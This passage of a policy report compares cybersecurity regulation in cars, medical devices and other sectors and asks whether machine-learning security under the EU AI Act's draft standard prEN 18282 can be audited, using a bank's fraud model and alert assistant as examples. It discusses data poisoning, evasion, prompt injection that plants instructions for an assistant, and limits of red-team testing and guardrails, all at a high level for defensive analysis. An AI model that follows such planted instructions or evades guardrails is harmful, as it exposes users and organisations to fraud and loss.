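As a result, carmakers stopped selling several older models in Europe. Volkswagen dropped the Up, a small car from 2011, and the T6.1 version of its Transporter van. Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan and most versions of the 718 Boxster and Cayman, but kept selling the petrol Macan in countries without the rule, including the United States. Thomas Schäfer, then head of the Volkswagen brand, said the Up would have needed a completely new electronic architecture, which would have been too expensive.

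Whether a carmaker upgrades a model depends on how much longer it plans to sell it. In an invented example, new electronics cost €100 million and the company sells 20,000 cars a year at a profit of €2,000 each. A model with two years left would earn €80 million, so the company would drop it. A model with five years left would earn €200 million, so the company would upgrade it. The companies had other reasons to retire these cars, including plans for electric replacements, so the rule probably brought forward some decisions they would have made anyway.

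The withdrawals are still good evidence that the rule had force. If documents alone had satisfied the authorities, Porsche would surely have produced them and kept selling the Macan. But part of the difficulty may have been a different kind of paperwork. The regulation requires evidence that a company managed security throughout a car's design, and nobody can go back and do this for a car designed ten years earlier. To allow for this, the regulation accepted weaker evidence for approvals before July 2024.

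No public study seems to have compared carmakers' security budgets before and after the regulation. Withdrawing a model isn't security spending, and it doesn't make cars already on the road more secure. Carmakers often use the same electronics worldwide, so the European rule probably benefits some American buyers too, which makes American sales a weaker comparison group.

### Medical devices: from recommendations to refusals

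The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device can go on sale, published its first cybersecurity guidance in 2005. Its 2014 guidance recommended what manufacturers should include in an application, and its 2016 guidance covered devices already in use. None of this guidance was legally binding. The FDA could ask about security as part of a device's safety, but it asked Congress for explicit authority.

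The dangers of insecure medical devices became harder to dismiss. In 2015 the FDA told hospitals to stop using one model of infusion pump because an attacker could change the dose through the hospital's network. In 2017 about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States needed a software update to fix a security flaw. Researchers had found both flaws, and no attack using them was known to have harmed a patient.

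In December 2022, Congress passed a law requiring the maker of any new medical device that contains software and can connect to the internet to give the FDA three main things: a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, evidence of processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and a list of its software components. The requirement took effect in March 2023, but the FDA said it would generally not refuse applications on these grounds alone until October 2023. Much of this was already in the FDA's guidance, but the law made it mandatory.

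There is no good public count of applications refused for security reasons. Many manufacturers now apply through an electronic form that asks for the security documents, so a missing document is more likely to delay an application than to lead to a formal refusal. Manufacturers must have paid for some extra documents and testing, but the available data doesn't show how much they spent or how many had already followed the guidance.

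The law generally does not apply to older devices unless the maker changes one enough to need a new application. If hospitals kept devices for ten years and replaced a tenth of them every year, 70% would still predate the rule three years after the refusals began. Any effect on attacks would therefore be slow to appear. FDA reviewers also work mainly from documents, including the manufacturer's own test reports, and do not normally attack the device themselves.

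### The six sectors compared

| Sector | Trigger | Years of voluntary rules | Gatekeeper | Form of check | Sanction | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment cards | Bulk theft of card numbers | No shared voluntary standard before 2004 | Card networks, through banks | Outside assessor for the largest merchants, self-assessment for most small ones | Fines, loss of card payments | 27.9% of firms had every control in place in 2019; no clean estimate for breaches |
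| Electricity | 2003 blackout, not caused by hackers | 3 to 5 | None; companies keep operating | Audits | Up to $1 million a day | 31% of companies listed a critical asset in 2008; effect on security unknown |
| Pipelines | 2021 ransomware attack | 11 | None; TSA approves plans | Plan approval and inspection | Civil penalties | None published |
| Defence | Poor compliance with a binding standard | None, but about 8 of self-attestation | The Pentagon and large contractors | Self-assessment; outside checks suspended | Loss of contracts, False Claims Act | Small survey found security spending mostly steady after the pause |
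| Cars | 2015 Jeep demonstration | About 6 | Vehicle approval authorities | Review of company processes and each vehicle type | No sale | Several models withdrawn; budgets unknown |
| Medical devices | Demonstrated weaknesses | 18 | FDA | Review of documents before sale | No sale | None published |

Nobody has a convincing estimate of how much any of these rules raised security budgets, so the comparison is more useful for judging whether similar rules could work for machine learning than for predicting how much they would raise spending.

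### Whether machine learning is similar enough

Some gatekeepers for machine learning already exist. The FDA reviews medical devices that contain trained models, and in draft guidance from January 2025 it asks manufacturers to consider data poisoning and evasion. The Pentagon is planning a security framework for the AI it buys. But a bank that builds its own fraud model doesn't have to sell it, so no customer or approval authority can reject it. A gatekeeper must also be willing to go without the product. The Pentagon made concessions when it feared losing small suppliers, and it might find a frontier developer even harder to replace. A car regulator can refuse approval more easily because drivers can buy a different car.

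The lack of a settled technical standard is a more serious obstacle for ML-specific security than for ordinary security. A developer could protect the servers that hold its model weights with controls much like those in NIST SP 800-171. There is no equally accepted list of controls for poisoning, and some published defences make a model worse. This also weakens the threat of punishment for false attestation. A court can establish whether a company required a second proof of identity at login, but it would struggle to assess a claim that a model was "resistant to poisoning". However, the car regulation came into force before the main engineering standard for vehicle security, ISO/SAE 21434, was published in August 2021. Regulators instead required a process for managing risks and listed threats to consider. They could do the same for machine learning, but would have to rely more on assessors'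 judgement.

The Jeep and pacemaker cases led to action without a known victim, because researchers could show what an attacker might do. The pipeline rules came in partly because drivers were queuing for petrol, and a poisoned fraud model would cause no such visible disruption. Researchers have already demonstrated many attacks on machine learning models, but they can't take apart a bank's private fraud model as they can a car or a pacemaker they have bought. The bank can always reply that an attack on a laboratory copy wouldn't work on the real one.

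The pace of change may be the hardest problem. Carmakers and device makers spend years on a product, which leaves time for a review before it goes on sale. A CMMC certificate lasts three years, and even a yearly assessment would miss most versions of a fraud model that the bank retrains monthly. Approving a company's processes avoids some of this, as the car regulation does. The FDA has another solution under the same 2022 legislation. A manufacturer can describe in advance how it will update a device, including by retraining its model, and how it will test the result. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again. This works when the changes are predictable, but it would be much less useful to a frontier developer whose next model may have abilities that nobody planned for. Rapid replacement does help regulators in one way, because an AI developer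 will often have retired its old models before a new rule takes effect, whereas Volkswagen had to decide what to do with a car designed more than ten years earlier.

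## Can security for machine learning be written as requirements that an auditor can check?

Like the UN rules for secure cars, the AI Act imposes a security duty before engineers have agreed on a standard. The draft European standard, prEN 18282, is detailed enough to try out on the bank's fraud model.

### What Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires

Article 15(5) requires a high-risk AI system to withstand attempts by outsiders to change its use, its outputs or its performance. The protections must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

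An auditor couldn't check much against this text alone. It sets no level of resilience, and the word "appropriate" is vague enough that two honest auditors could examine the same model and disagree. It covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties", which may or may not include a bank employee who poisons the training data. It also doesn't name prompt injection, although an injected instruction might count as an input designed to make the model err.

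The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafted prEN 18282 to fill in the detail. The draft covers only ML-specific security and leaves conventional security to other standards, which it does not make compulsory. A company could therefore follow all of it and still run its model on unpatched servers, unless another rule required patching. The draft is meant for high-risk systems, but a company can apply it to others. The bank could use it for the fraud model even though the AI Act's list of high-risk uses exempts fraud detection.

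### Applying the draft to the fraud model

The provider, which is the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, does most of the work. It describes the system's circumstances and assets, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and works out the risks. It then chooses measures, tests them and documents everything. The table applies these steps to poisoning of the bank's fraud model, using illustrative examples that are not requirements from the draft.

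| Step | What records could prove | What needs judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circumstances and assets | The bank has listed its training data, model weights and outside suppliers | Whether the list is complete |
| Vulnerabilities | The bank has noted that the model learns from payments it let through itself | Whether there are weaknesses nobody has thought of |
| Threats | The bank has considered a fraudster who rehearses on an imitation model | How capable a real fraudster would be |
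| Risks | The bank has multiplied a probability by a loss | Whether either number is right |
| Prevent | Payments wait 90 days before entering the training data, so customers can report fraud | Whether 90 days is long enough |
| Detect | Every new model is run on a fixed set of past frauds | Whether new frauds will resemble old ones |
| Respond | Staff went back to the previous model within an hour in a drill | Whether they would notice a real attack |
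| Resolve | The bank deleted suspect records and retrained the model | Whether any bad records remain |
| Control | A person checks every transfer above €5,000, whatever its score | Whether €5,000 is the right limit |
| Testing | The bank ran simulated attacks before release | Whether the attacks were realistic |
| Acceptance criteria | The results met the bank's pass mark | Whether the pass mark was high enough |
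| Documentation | Every required document exists | Whether the documents describe the real system |

Records can usually show that the bank did something, but not that it did enough. One exception is the asset list, which an auditor can check against the draft's binding annex of AI-specific assets. A fixed list should make it harder to repeat what happened in electricity, where many companies started their lists from scratch and listed no assets.

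The risk calculation is the weakest step, because every later step depends on its result. In the earlier example, a 20% yearly chance of losing €300,000 gave an expected loss of €60,000. If the bank writes 2% instead, the expected loss falls to €6,000, and hardly any defence looks worth buying. The auditor can check the multiplication but has almost no data on how often criminals poison fraud models.

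It also matters whose losses the bank counts. The draft defines cybersecurity risk in terms of loss or disruption, and one of its notes refers to harm "to an organization". A bank that took the note literally could leave out its customers' losses, and the rule would then recreate the problem of external loss that it was meant to fix. But the draft's introduction mentions harm to people's safety, health and rights, so an auditor would have grounds to object to the omission.

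Definitions could cause similar trouble with evasion. The draft describes an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation", which suits a photograph with a little noise added but not a payment that a fraudster can change freely. Its definition of model evasion is broader and should cover such payments, but a bank that tested only small changes could cite the narrower definition.

The draft gives prompt injection less attention than the older attacks. It has about eleven pages on the five problems in Article 15(5), with separate passages on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each one. It covers all threats to generative AI in roughly one page. For the bank, that page would matter mostly for the assistant that summarises alerts.

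### The problem of acceptance criteria

A test needs a pass mark. The draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but its clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long. That is too short to set pass marks for every attack on every kind of system, so providers will probably have to choose many of their own. iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* lists the contents of a parallel draft for ordinary digital products. In that draft, individual steps of risk management have their own assessment criteria, so an auditor would at least know what to look for at each step.

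Setting a pass mark for the fraud model is hard because the result depends on who designs the attacks. Suppose the rule is that no more than 5% of simulated attacks may succeed. A naive search like the one in Zeng and colleagues' loan-default experiment would miss nearly all the attacks that would work, so a bank could pass or fail depending only on which test is used.

The simulated attacker's knowledge also matters, because Paladini and colleagues found that less informed attackers are easier to catch. The draft rightly includes a clause on attacker knowledge, since a bank that could choose would be tempted to assume an attacker who knows little.

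A pass mark for blocking attacks also needs a limit on false alarms, or the bank could pass by blocking nearly every payment. If a bank handles a million honest payments a month and a new defence raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%, it delays another 5,000 payments. The bank will care about those customers even if a security auditor doesn't, and it may quietly loosen the defence after the audit.

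The drafters seem aware that they can't prescribe a single answer. If a particular technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use something else and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense, since some defences against poisoning make a model worse. It also means that the auditor will sometimes have to judge a written argument.

Vague criteria are a more serious problem in a harmonised standard because of its legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption of compliance shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. An authority that suspected a model was insecure would have to show that the provider had not followed the standard, or that the standard was not enough. That would be difficult if the provider had set a low pass mark and met it. For most of the high-risk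 uses listed in the AI Act, the provider also checks conformity itself, without an outside auditor.

### Where the draft stands

On 7 May 2026, the standards bodies opened the enquiry, a 12-week vote among their national members on the CEN-CENELEC draft. The draft's catalogue entry gives August 2025 as the due date for this step, so it came more than eight months late. The entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

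No result of the enquiry seems to be public. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's site on standards and quality, still listed the CEN-CENELEC draft, prEN 18282, as under development in September 2026, and a European standards catalogue still showed it under its draft number in mid-November. The Commission does not appear to have cited it in the Official Journal, so following it doesn't yet create a presumption of compliance.

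EN 18286, which covers quality management for high-risk AI, was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act to complete this route. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That was about a year after the standard's enquiry began. At the same pace, the security standard would reach the Official Journal around May 2027.

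CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry went well, and that comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. They describe the measure as exceptional and temporary. If they skip the vote on prEN 18282, acceptance criteria that an expert had flagged as too vague during the enquiry could still end up in the version that gives companies legal protection.

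Outsiders also have trouble following the process. The German edition of the CEN-CENELEC draft costs at least €149.80. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outside access matters especially for security because the people best able to spot a weak test are often academic researchers who don't sit on the committees.

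### How specific the other standards are

Several other documents cover some of the same topics as prEN 18282, so companies don't have to wait for it. These documents are all voluntary unless a customer or a law makes them binding.

| Document | Status | Who or what it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Developers and operators of AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in December 2023 | How an organisation manages AI in general |
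| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft published in December 2025 | Security of AI systems, and attack and defence using AI |
| NIST control overlays for AI | Proposed in August 2025, still in development in early 2026 | Five common ways of using or developing AI |
| SL5 standard | Draft | Frontier developers facing the most capable states |

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), from the European telecoms standards body ETSI, is the most immediately usable of these. It sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems, and its September 2025 version is 16 pages long. Some of the requirements are easy to audit. A developer that shares parts of a model must publish a cryptographic hash for each part, which is a short code computed from the file. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the code and will get a different result if somebody has altered the file. A developer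 must also record where it obtained public training data. But the testing requirements call for a security assessment before release without setting a score that the model must reach.

Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee, nevertheless says that the framework lets organisations have "full confidence" in resilient AI systems, according to Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. This is hard to accept when the drafters of prEN 18282 state that their longer document can't guarantee protection against every attack. Following ETSI's standard also doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for that purpose.

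ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest to certify and the least specific about attacks. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, and keep improving. An accredited auditor can verify all of this from records and interviews. The bank could get a certificate without the auditor attacking the fraud model. Similarly, the Norwegian grid operators could hold a certificate for ordinary information security without being technically more secure.

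NIST's two projects build on its conventional security guidance. The Cyber AI Profile takes the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as having an inventory of assets, and describes what each means for AI. It helps set priorities but is too general for a pass-or-fail audit. The control overlays should be more exact, because they adapt individual controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue that US government agencies already use. One proposed overlay covers organisations that use and fine-tune predictive AI, which would fit the fraud model well. American auditors have long checked such controls, so this may be the most promising route to an auditable standard. But a familiar control, such as restricting access to training data, wouldn't stop poisoning that arrives through the bank's own payment system.

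The SL5 draft deals with a narrower problem, mainly how to stop a state from stealing model weights. This is easier to write as checkable requirements, since a file is either on a particular network or not. For example, a rule could cap all data leaving a facility at one megabyte a second. An auditor could measure that directly, and an intruder would need more than 11 days to send out a one-terabyte model. But companies can't yet buy SL5 protection, so every company would fail an honest audit today. A developer that met the standard in full could also still sell a model that follows planted instructions.

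### Why passing a test doesn't show that a model is secure

An auditor can check whether a door is locked, but nobody knows how to make a language model ignore every planted instruction or a classifier resist every misleading input, so testing these systems can only show which of the attempted attacks failed.

Suppose one in 10,000 attack prompts would fool the bank's assistant. A tester who tries 1,000 of them at random has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, in which case the assistant passes. A criminal who then runs 10,000 automated attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. Real attackers do better because they learn from each failure. Developers can also train a model against a published test until it passes, without making it much safer against other attacks.

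For some models, researchers can prove a limited guarantee, such as that changing an image by less than a set amount will not alter the model's answer. An auditor could check such a proof, and it covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, as long as the changes stay within that amount. It would be of little use to the bank, because a fraudster doesn't have to keep a payment close to an ordinary one.

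### NIST's proof and the case for continuous updating

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, who also worked on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, argues that the problem with language models is permanent. The paper considers guardrails, the filters and rules that determine which prompts a model will answer. In June 2026, NIST presented the work as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

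The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931 that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a large number, n. Some forbidden prompts are so irregular that no computer program shorter than n bits can print them. Such prompts must exist, because there are only finitely many short programs, each prints at most one prompt, and there are infinitely many forbidden prompts.
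2. Suppose that a checker could prove this fact about a particular prompt.
3. A program could then search through every prompt and every possible proof, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. This program would be short. It has to contain the number n, but writing down even a billion takes only about 30 bits.
5. A short program would then have printed a prompt that no short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove the fact, although it is true of infinitely many prompts.

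The argument establishes less than NIST's announcement suggests. It shows that a checker can't prove how complicated certain prompts are, but a filter can block those prompts without determining their complexity. A filter could also stop every attack by refusing any prompt it can't prove harmless, though the assistant would then be nearly useless. The proof therefore doesn't by itself establish Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy.

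Real systems limit the length of prompts, so a complete list of the dangerous ones could exist in principle. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case, but the practical obstacle, the number of possible prompts, is more convincing. With just 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^1431 prompts of 1,000 characters, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

Vassilev's observations about language are the better argument. The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A filter that checks only the words must either refuse or answer all three. Vassilev also cites recent experiments in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Both points apply to the assistant, but not directly to the fraud model.

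NIST's recommendations would hold even if the proof had gaps. NIST advises organisations to run red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) continuously, update their guardrails whenever a new attack appears, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than the attacker has.

Suppose a criminal spends €2,000 finding a prompt that fools the bank's assistant and then steals €1,000 a day until the bank fixes the problem. If the fix takes ten days, the criminal makes €8,000. If it takes one day, the criminal loses €1,000 and has little reason to try again. But Vassilev warns that attackers soon reuse a weakness against other companies that share it. If the same prompt works for a day at each of five banks, the criminal makes €3,000, so one bank's quick response may not be enough to deter the attack.

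This approach fits badly with a certificate that lasts three years. An auditor would have to examine how quickly the bank dealt with each new attack over the past year, rather than its security on the day of the visit. prEN 18282 partly addresses this by including life-cycle triggers for testing. If every monthly retraining triggered a full manual test at €10,000, the bank would pay €120,000 a year, so it would presumably automate most of the testing or retrain less often.

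### The argument against relying on language models

Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, questions whether companies should use language models to design or run security systems if nobody can make the models secure. Ludvigsen finds that these uses often conflict with good security practice and with the duties in several EU laws. A language model produces a statistically likely answer, so nobody can fully predict what it will do, and attackers can manipulate it or trick it into leaking data.

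Ludvigsen thinks symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules written by people, would avoid most of these weaknesses, although it also has trouble meeting requirements to trace how a system reached a result. Ludvigsen proposes surrounding language models with other safeguards, going beyond the legal minimum, and in some situations not using language models.

Part of the case is out of date. Ludvigsen cites studies of GitHub Copilot, mostly from 2022 and 2023, as evidence that language models can write only simple code, but the models have improved greatly since then. The objection about manipulation has held up better, because even a very capable model can follow a planted instruction.

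Explicit rules are easier to audit. If the bank holds every transfer above €10,000 to a new recipient, an auditor can read the rule and confirm in minutes that it works. But a fraudster can discover the limit in a few attempts and send €9,900 instead. Banks use trained models because criminals get around simple rules, so replacing the fraud model with rules would make audits easier but let more fraud through. The case for removing a model is stronger for the assistant, which the bank could manage without if it only saves analysts a few minutes per alert.

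### What process requirements can still do

A standard can be useful without guaranteeing a secure model, just as checking that a kitchen keeps its fridge cold is useful even though it can't guarantee that nobody will fall ill. The Israeli survey and the hospital studies suggest that ordinary security measures reduce attacks without stopping them all. The same may be true of ML-specific ones, though nobody has measured it.

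A required process also produces evidence that would otherwise not exist. If the bank has to keep every version of its model and training data, it can work out when a poisoning attack began and which data to remove. Without them, it might have to rebuild the model from data it no longer trusts. The saved versions could also help victims prove in court that the bank was at fault.

A firm can carry out a required security process without serious effort. A red team that reports no problems may have tested a secure system or may not have tried very hard, and the paperwork would look the same. An auditor could tell the difference by testing the process itself. For example, the auditor could add 200 poisoned records to a copy of the bank's training data and count how many the bank's checks catch. Catching 180 would show that the checks work on that kind of poisoning, while catching only five would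 show that they do little to stop it. This test needs auditors with unusual skills, and the bank would have to let them handle customers' data.

Limits on what a model can do are even easier to check, and they hold when the model's own defences fail. If the assistant can read alerts but has no permission to release a payment, a planted instruction can mislead an analyst but can't move money by itself. An auditor can confirm the assistant's permissions from the system's settings without knowing anything about prompt injection. The fraud model is harder to restrict, because the bank bought it to decide on payments without a person. Lowering the limit for human review from €5,000 to €500 would cap the loss from each bad decision, but the bank might have to hire so many reviewers that the model was no longer worth running.

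## What organisations do about the security of their machine learning

Most standards for AI security have appeared since late 2023. When researchers questioned developers before then, few had any defences specific to machine learning. More firms now say they assess the security of their AI, but surveys rarely show whether they protect the models themselves or whether a rule made them do it.

### What practitioners did before the standards

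Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, including two banks, for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Three organisations said they secured their machine learning systems, 22 said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer.

All 28 organisations considered AI security important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said that attacks on models looked "futuristic" next to phishing and malware. That may have been a sensible view of the risks in 2020, but few organisations could judge them well, because only five had a working knowledge of such attacks. Many analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits already resisted these attacks. One organisation that rented its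 machine learning from a provider expected the provider to take care of security. In Tsoy's model, firms do less about security when their provider does more, but this organisation seems to have relied on its provider without checking what the provider did.

The sample included only 28 organisations, none of them start-ups. Ten worked in cybersecurity, so the average firm was probably less prepared than those in the sample.

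Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and counted how many protective measures each organisation had, from none to seven. The number depended on whether the organisation had already been attacked, how likely it thought an attack was in the next year, and how far its use of AI had advanced. The organisation's size made no significant difference.

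The Gordon–Loeb model would predict much of this, since a firm that expects more attacks has more reason to pay for protection. But about half of the practitioners thought an attack in the next year was unlikely, and some had poor reasons for feeling safe. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. A bank might say the same about its fraud model, even though every customer adds to the training data by making payments.

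Only five people described an attack that exploited machine learning. Two of the cases were errors in self-driving vehicles that may have been accidents. In another, a partner company's employees, who feared that automation would replace them, stalled or sabotaged their work labelling training data.

The survey can't show that attacks led firms to buy defences, because firms with better monitoring also notice more attacks. Its list of measures included documentation and incident response, which a firm may have for other reasons. Grosse and colleagues did not test whether regulation predicted the number of defences. Only a few respondents mentioned legal compliance, mostly about personal data.

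Many developers had not adopted voluntary documentation standards either. A model card is a short description that a developer publishes with a model. Appel cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models examined had one, and fewer than a fifth of the cards covered risks and limitations. The standard templates also left out most security information, so a developer could fill one in completely without saying whether anyone had attacked the model.

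### What firms report now

In the World Economic Forum's latest survey, 64% of business leaders said their organisation assessed the security of AI tools, according to SC Media's *Security risk assessments for AI tools nearly double*. The figure was 37% a year earlier, according to Briefly's *Businesses are finally asking whether their AI is secure*. An assessment could mean anything from a vendor questionnaire to a simulated attack, though. In July 2025, BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* reported a survey in which only 28% of organisations had carried out a full assessment specific to AI.

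Four surveys from 2026 give more detail about what firms do: Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026*, BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster*, and Bromiley's *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*. The people behind them all have some interest in the subject, so the table states what that interest is.

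| Survey | Respondents | Interest | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeltser | Over 300 security professionals | Promotes a framework for AI security | Firms mostly used general security tools; AI-specific products came last |
| Pentera | 300 US security leaders | Sells security testing | 75% used existing controls to protect AI; 50% lacked expertise |
| BCG | 302 security leaders, of whom 70 answered on AI controls | Sells consulting | 41% had formal AI governance; 23% monitored AI agents |
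| Bromiley | 536 practitioners and 57 senior leaders | Sponsored by a security vendor; SANS sells training | 50% of leaders but 36% of practitioners reported a formal AI risk programme |

In the first two surveys, firms mainly protected AI with tools they already had. Those tools are a reasonable way to protect model weights, but they do much less against payments made to poison a fraud model's training data, because those payments arrive as ordinary transactions.

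Agents are AI systems that choose their own steps and use other software to carry them out. Zeltser reports that security professionals often named agents' credentials as a top worry, yet these credentials were among the assets least likely to have a dedicated control. This is surprising, because permissions are easy to restrict and audit. According to BCG, fewer than 20% of firms had a system for governing the identities of agents and other software, and fewer than 20% had tools to detect prompt injection.

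With 70 respondents, 20% is only 14 firms, so these percentages are rough. BCG also reports that firms with more AI controls suffered less from AI-related threats. Across three kinds of threat, 18% to 29% of firms with at least seven controls reported significant harm, compared with 30% to 46% of firms with three or fewer. The groups had 18 and 26 firms respectively, so chance could explain much of the difference. Firms with many controls may also be better run in other ways.

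The gap between leaders and practitioners in the SANS survey is similarly uncertain. With only 57 leaders, the 50% figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. But a gap in this direction would make sense if some leaders believed their firm had a programme because they had approved a policy, while the people who build models had never seen it.

A rule could at least make firms decide who is accountable for AI security. One in eight of Zeltser's respondents said their organisation hadn't decided. These respondents were about twice as likely to report having no dedicated AI controls as those whose security chief was accountable. Their group was small, though, and naming somebody wouldn't necessarily give that person a budget.

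None of these surveys gives a clear figure for how many firms attack their own models. The SANS survey comes closest in wording, with 61% of practitioners using AI in red-team work, but that means using AI to attack systems of any kind. Kroll, which sells security services, reports that firms spend an average of 13% of their AI budgets on testing. That figure combines tests of AI models with the use of AI to test other security controls, so a bank could report the full 13% without testing whether its fraud model resists evasion.

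### What "spending on AI security" includes

About seven in ten security chiefs named AI as their top priority for new spending in a survey by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, according to Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*. But the two uses Jones mentions are automating security work, which uses AI to protect other systems, and managing identities and access, which may or may not protect AI.

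The same ambiguity affects other surveys. EY reports that 9% of senior security leaders devote at least a quarter of their security budget to AI tools for cybersecurity, and that this share should reach 48% within two years. A bank could double this spending, for example by buying software that processes security alerts, without making its fraud model any harder to fool.

Two sources deal more directly with protecting AI. ETR (2026), a technology research firm, surveyed 517 security leaders and found that protecting language models and other generative AI had overtaken cloud security as their top budget priority. According to Fintech News, S&P Global found that 30% of organisations had a dedicated budget for AI security, up ten percentage points. Another 53% paid for it from their existing security budget.

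These findings suggest that spending on protecting AI is rising, but they don't show by how much. A firm can create a dedicated budget without spending more, by moving €200,000 from one line of its accounts to another. It can also call AI security a top priority and spend little on it. Overall security spending rose by only 5% in the IANS survey, so a firm that had spent €10 million would have another €500,000. If all of that went on AI, and half of it bought AI tools for the security team, €250,000 would be left for protecting AI systems, or about 2.4% of the new budget. The firm could spend more on protecting AI by cutting something else, but other systems might then become less secure.

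Surveys give very different figures for growth in total security budgets. BCG puts growth in 2025 at 12%, compared with 5% from IANS. CFOtech US's *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (2026) reports that 74% of 750 IT decision-makers expected growth of at least 10% in 2026, in a survey paid for by Exabeam, a security software company. The surveys cover different firms and years, and Exabeam's figure is a forecast, but differences this large make it hard to detect the effect of a rule that might add a few percentage points.

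### Using regulation to win funding

The best evidence that rules influence AI teams comes from research on responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and security. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that they often cite regulation when they ask managers for money or staff. Rules that don't yet apply can also help, because a team can argue that the company will need the work once the AI Act takes effect. This is easier than persuading managers to pay for it on ethical grounds.

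Practitioners usually struggle to get resources for responsible-AI work. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. Citing a rule to argue for resources works especially well in companies that already have large legal and compliance departments. At a bank, for example, it might make it easier for data scientists to get money for testing the fraud model.

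Regulation also seems to influence what practitioners worry about. Privacy came first in all four of the studies that compared concerns, and companies have faced some of the strongest laws on privacy, such as the GDPR. But customers also care about privacy, so the law may not be the only reason.

None of this evidence measures security spending. About two-thirds of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show that a manager heard a legal argument and later approved a budget, but not whether the manager would have approved it anyway. ENISA's survey of general security budgets had the same weakness.

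Money for responsible AI may not go to security. If a bank hires a specialist to check whether its credit model treats women and men equally, its responsible-AI budget rises, but its fraud model is no harder to poison. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of machine learning, so their results may not apply to companies that build or use language models.

Deng and colleagues found reasons to doubt that formal commitments lead to real work. In regulated areas such as finance and health care, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the skills to do it. The review warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and documents that satisfy a regulator without changing its products. A security rule could have the same result if a bank created an AI security committee but gave it no money for testing.

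### What frontier developers promise

Frontier developers have published much more about their security plans than most companies. The table summarises the plans in force in mid-2025. Only Google DeepMind's plan used RAND's scale, on which security level 3 (SL3) should stop criminal groups and insiders.

| Developer | Published commitment | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Already protects its weights against most attackers; plans to stop states later | Current standard excludes states that specifically target the company, and some insiders |
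| Google DeepMind | Levels roughly equal to SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do | These are recommendations, and may depend on whether other developers do the same |
| OpenAI | A "High" standard, with a stricter "Critical" one to follow | Doesn't state which attackers the "High" standard should stop |

By June 2026, the developers' actual security was broadly equivalent to SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article that argues for stronger protection of the models companies use internally. Anthropic had some measures closer to SL4. It allowed only approved programs to run on certain systems and limited how fast data could leave its network. The second measure is much like the limit in the SL5 draft standard, but SL4 requires hardware to enforce such a limit.

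The SL3 rating is an outsider's estimate, and recent incidents suggest it may be too high. In April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The month before, a misconfigured publishing system had revealed information about the model, and Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. All three were failures of conventional security. The April incident doesn't disprove the rating, because the group apparently used the model without copying its weights, but a company that can stop malicious insiders should also be able to control a contractor's account.

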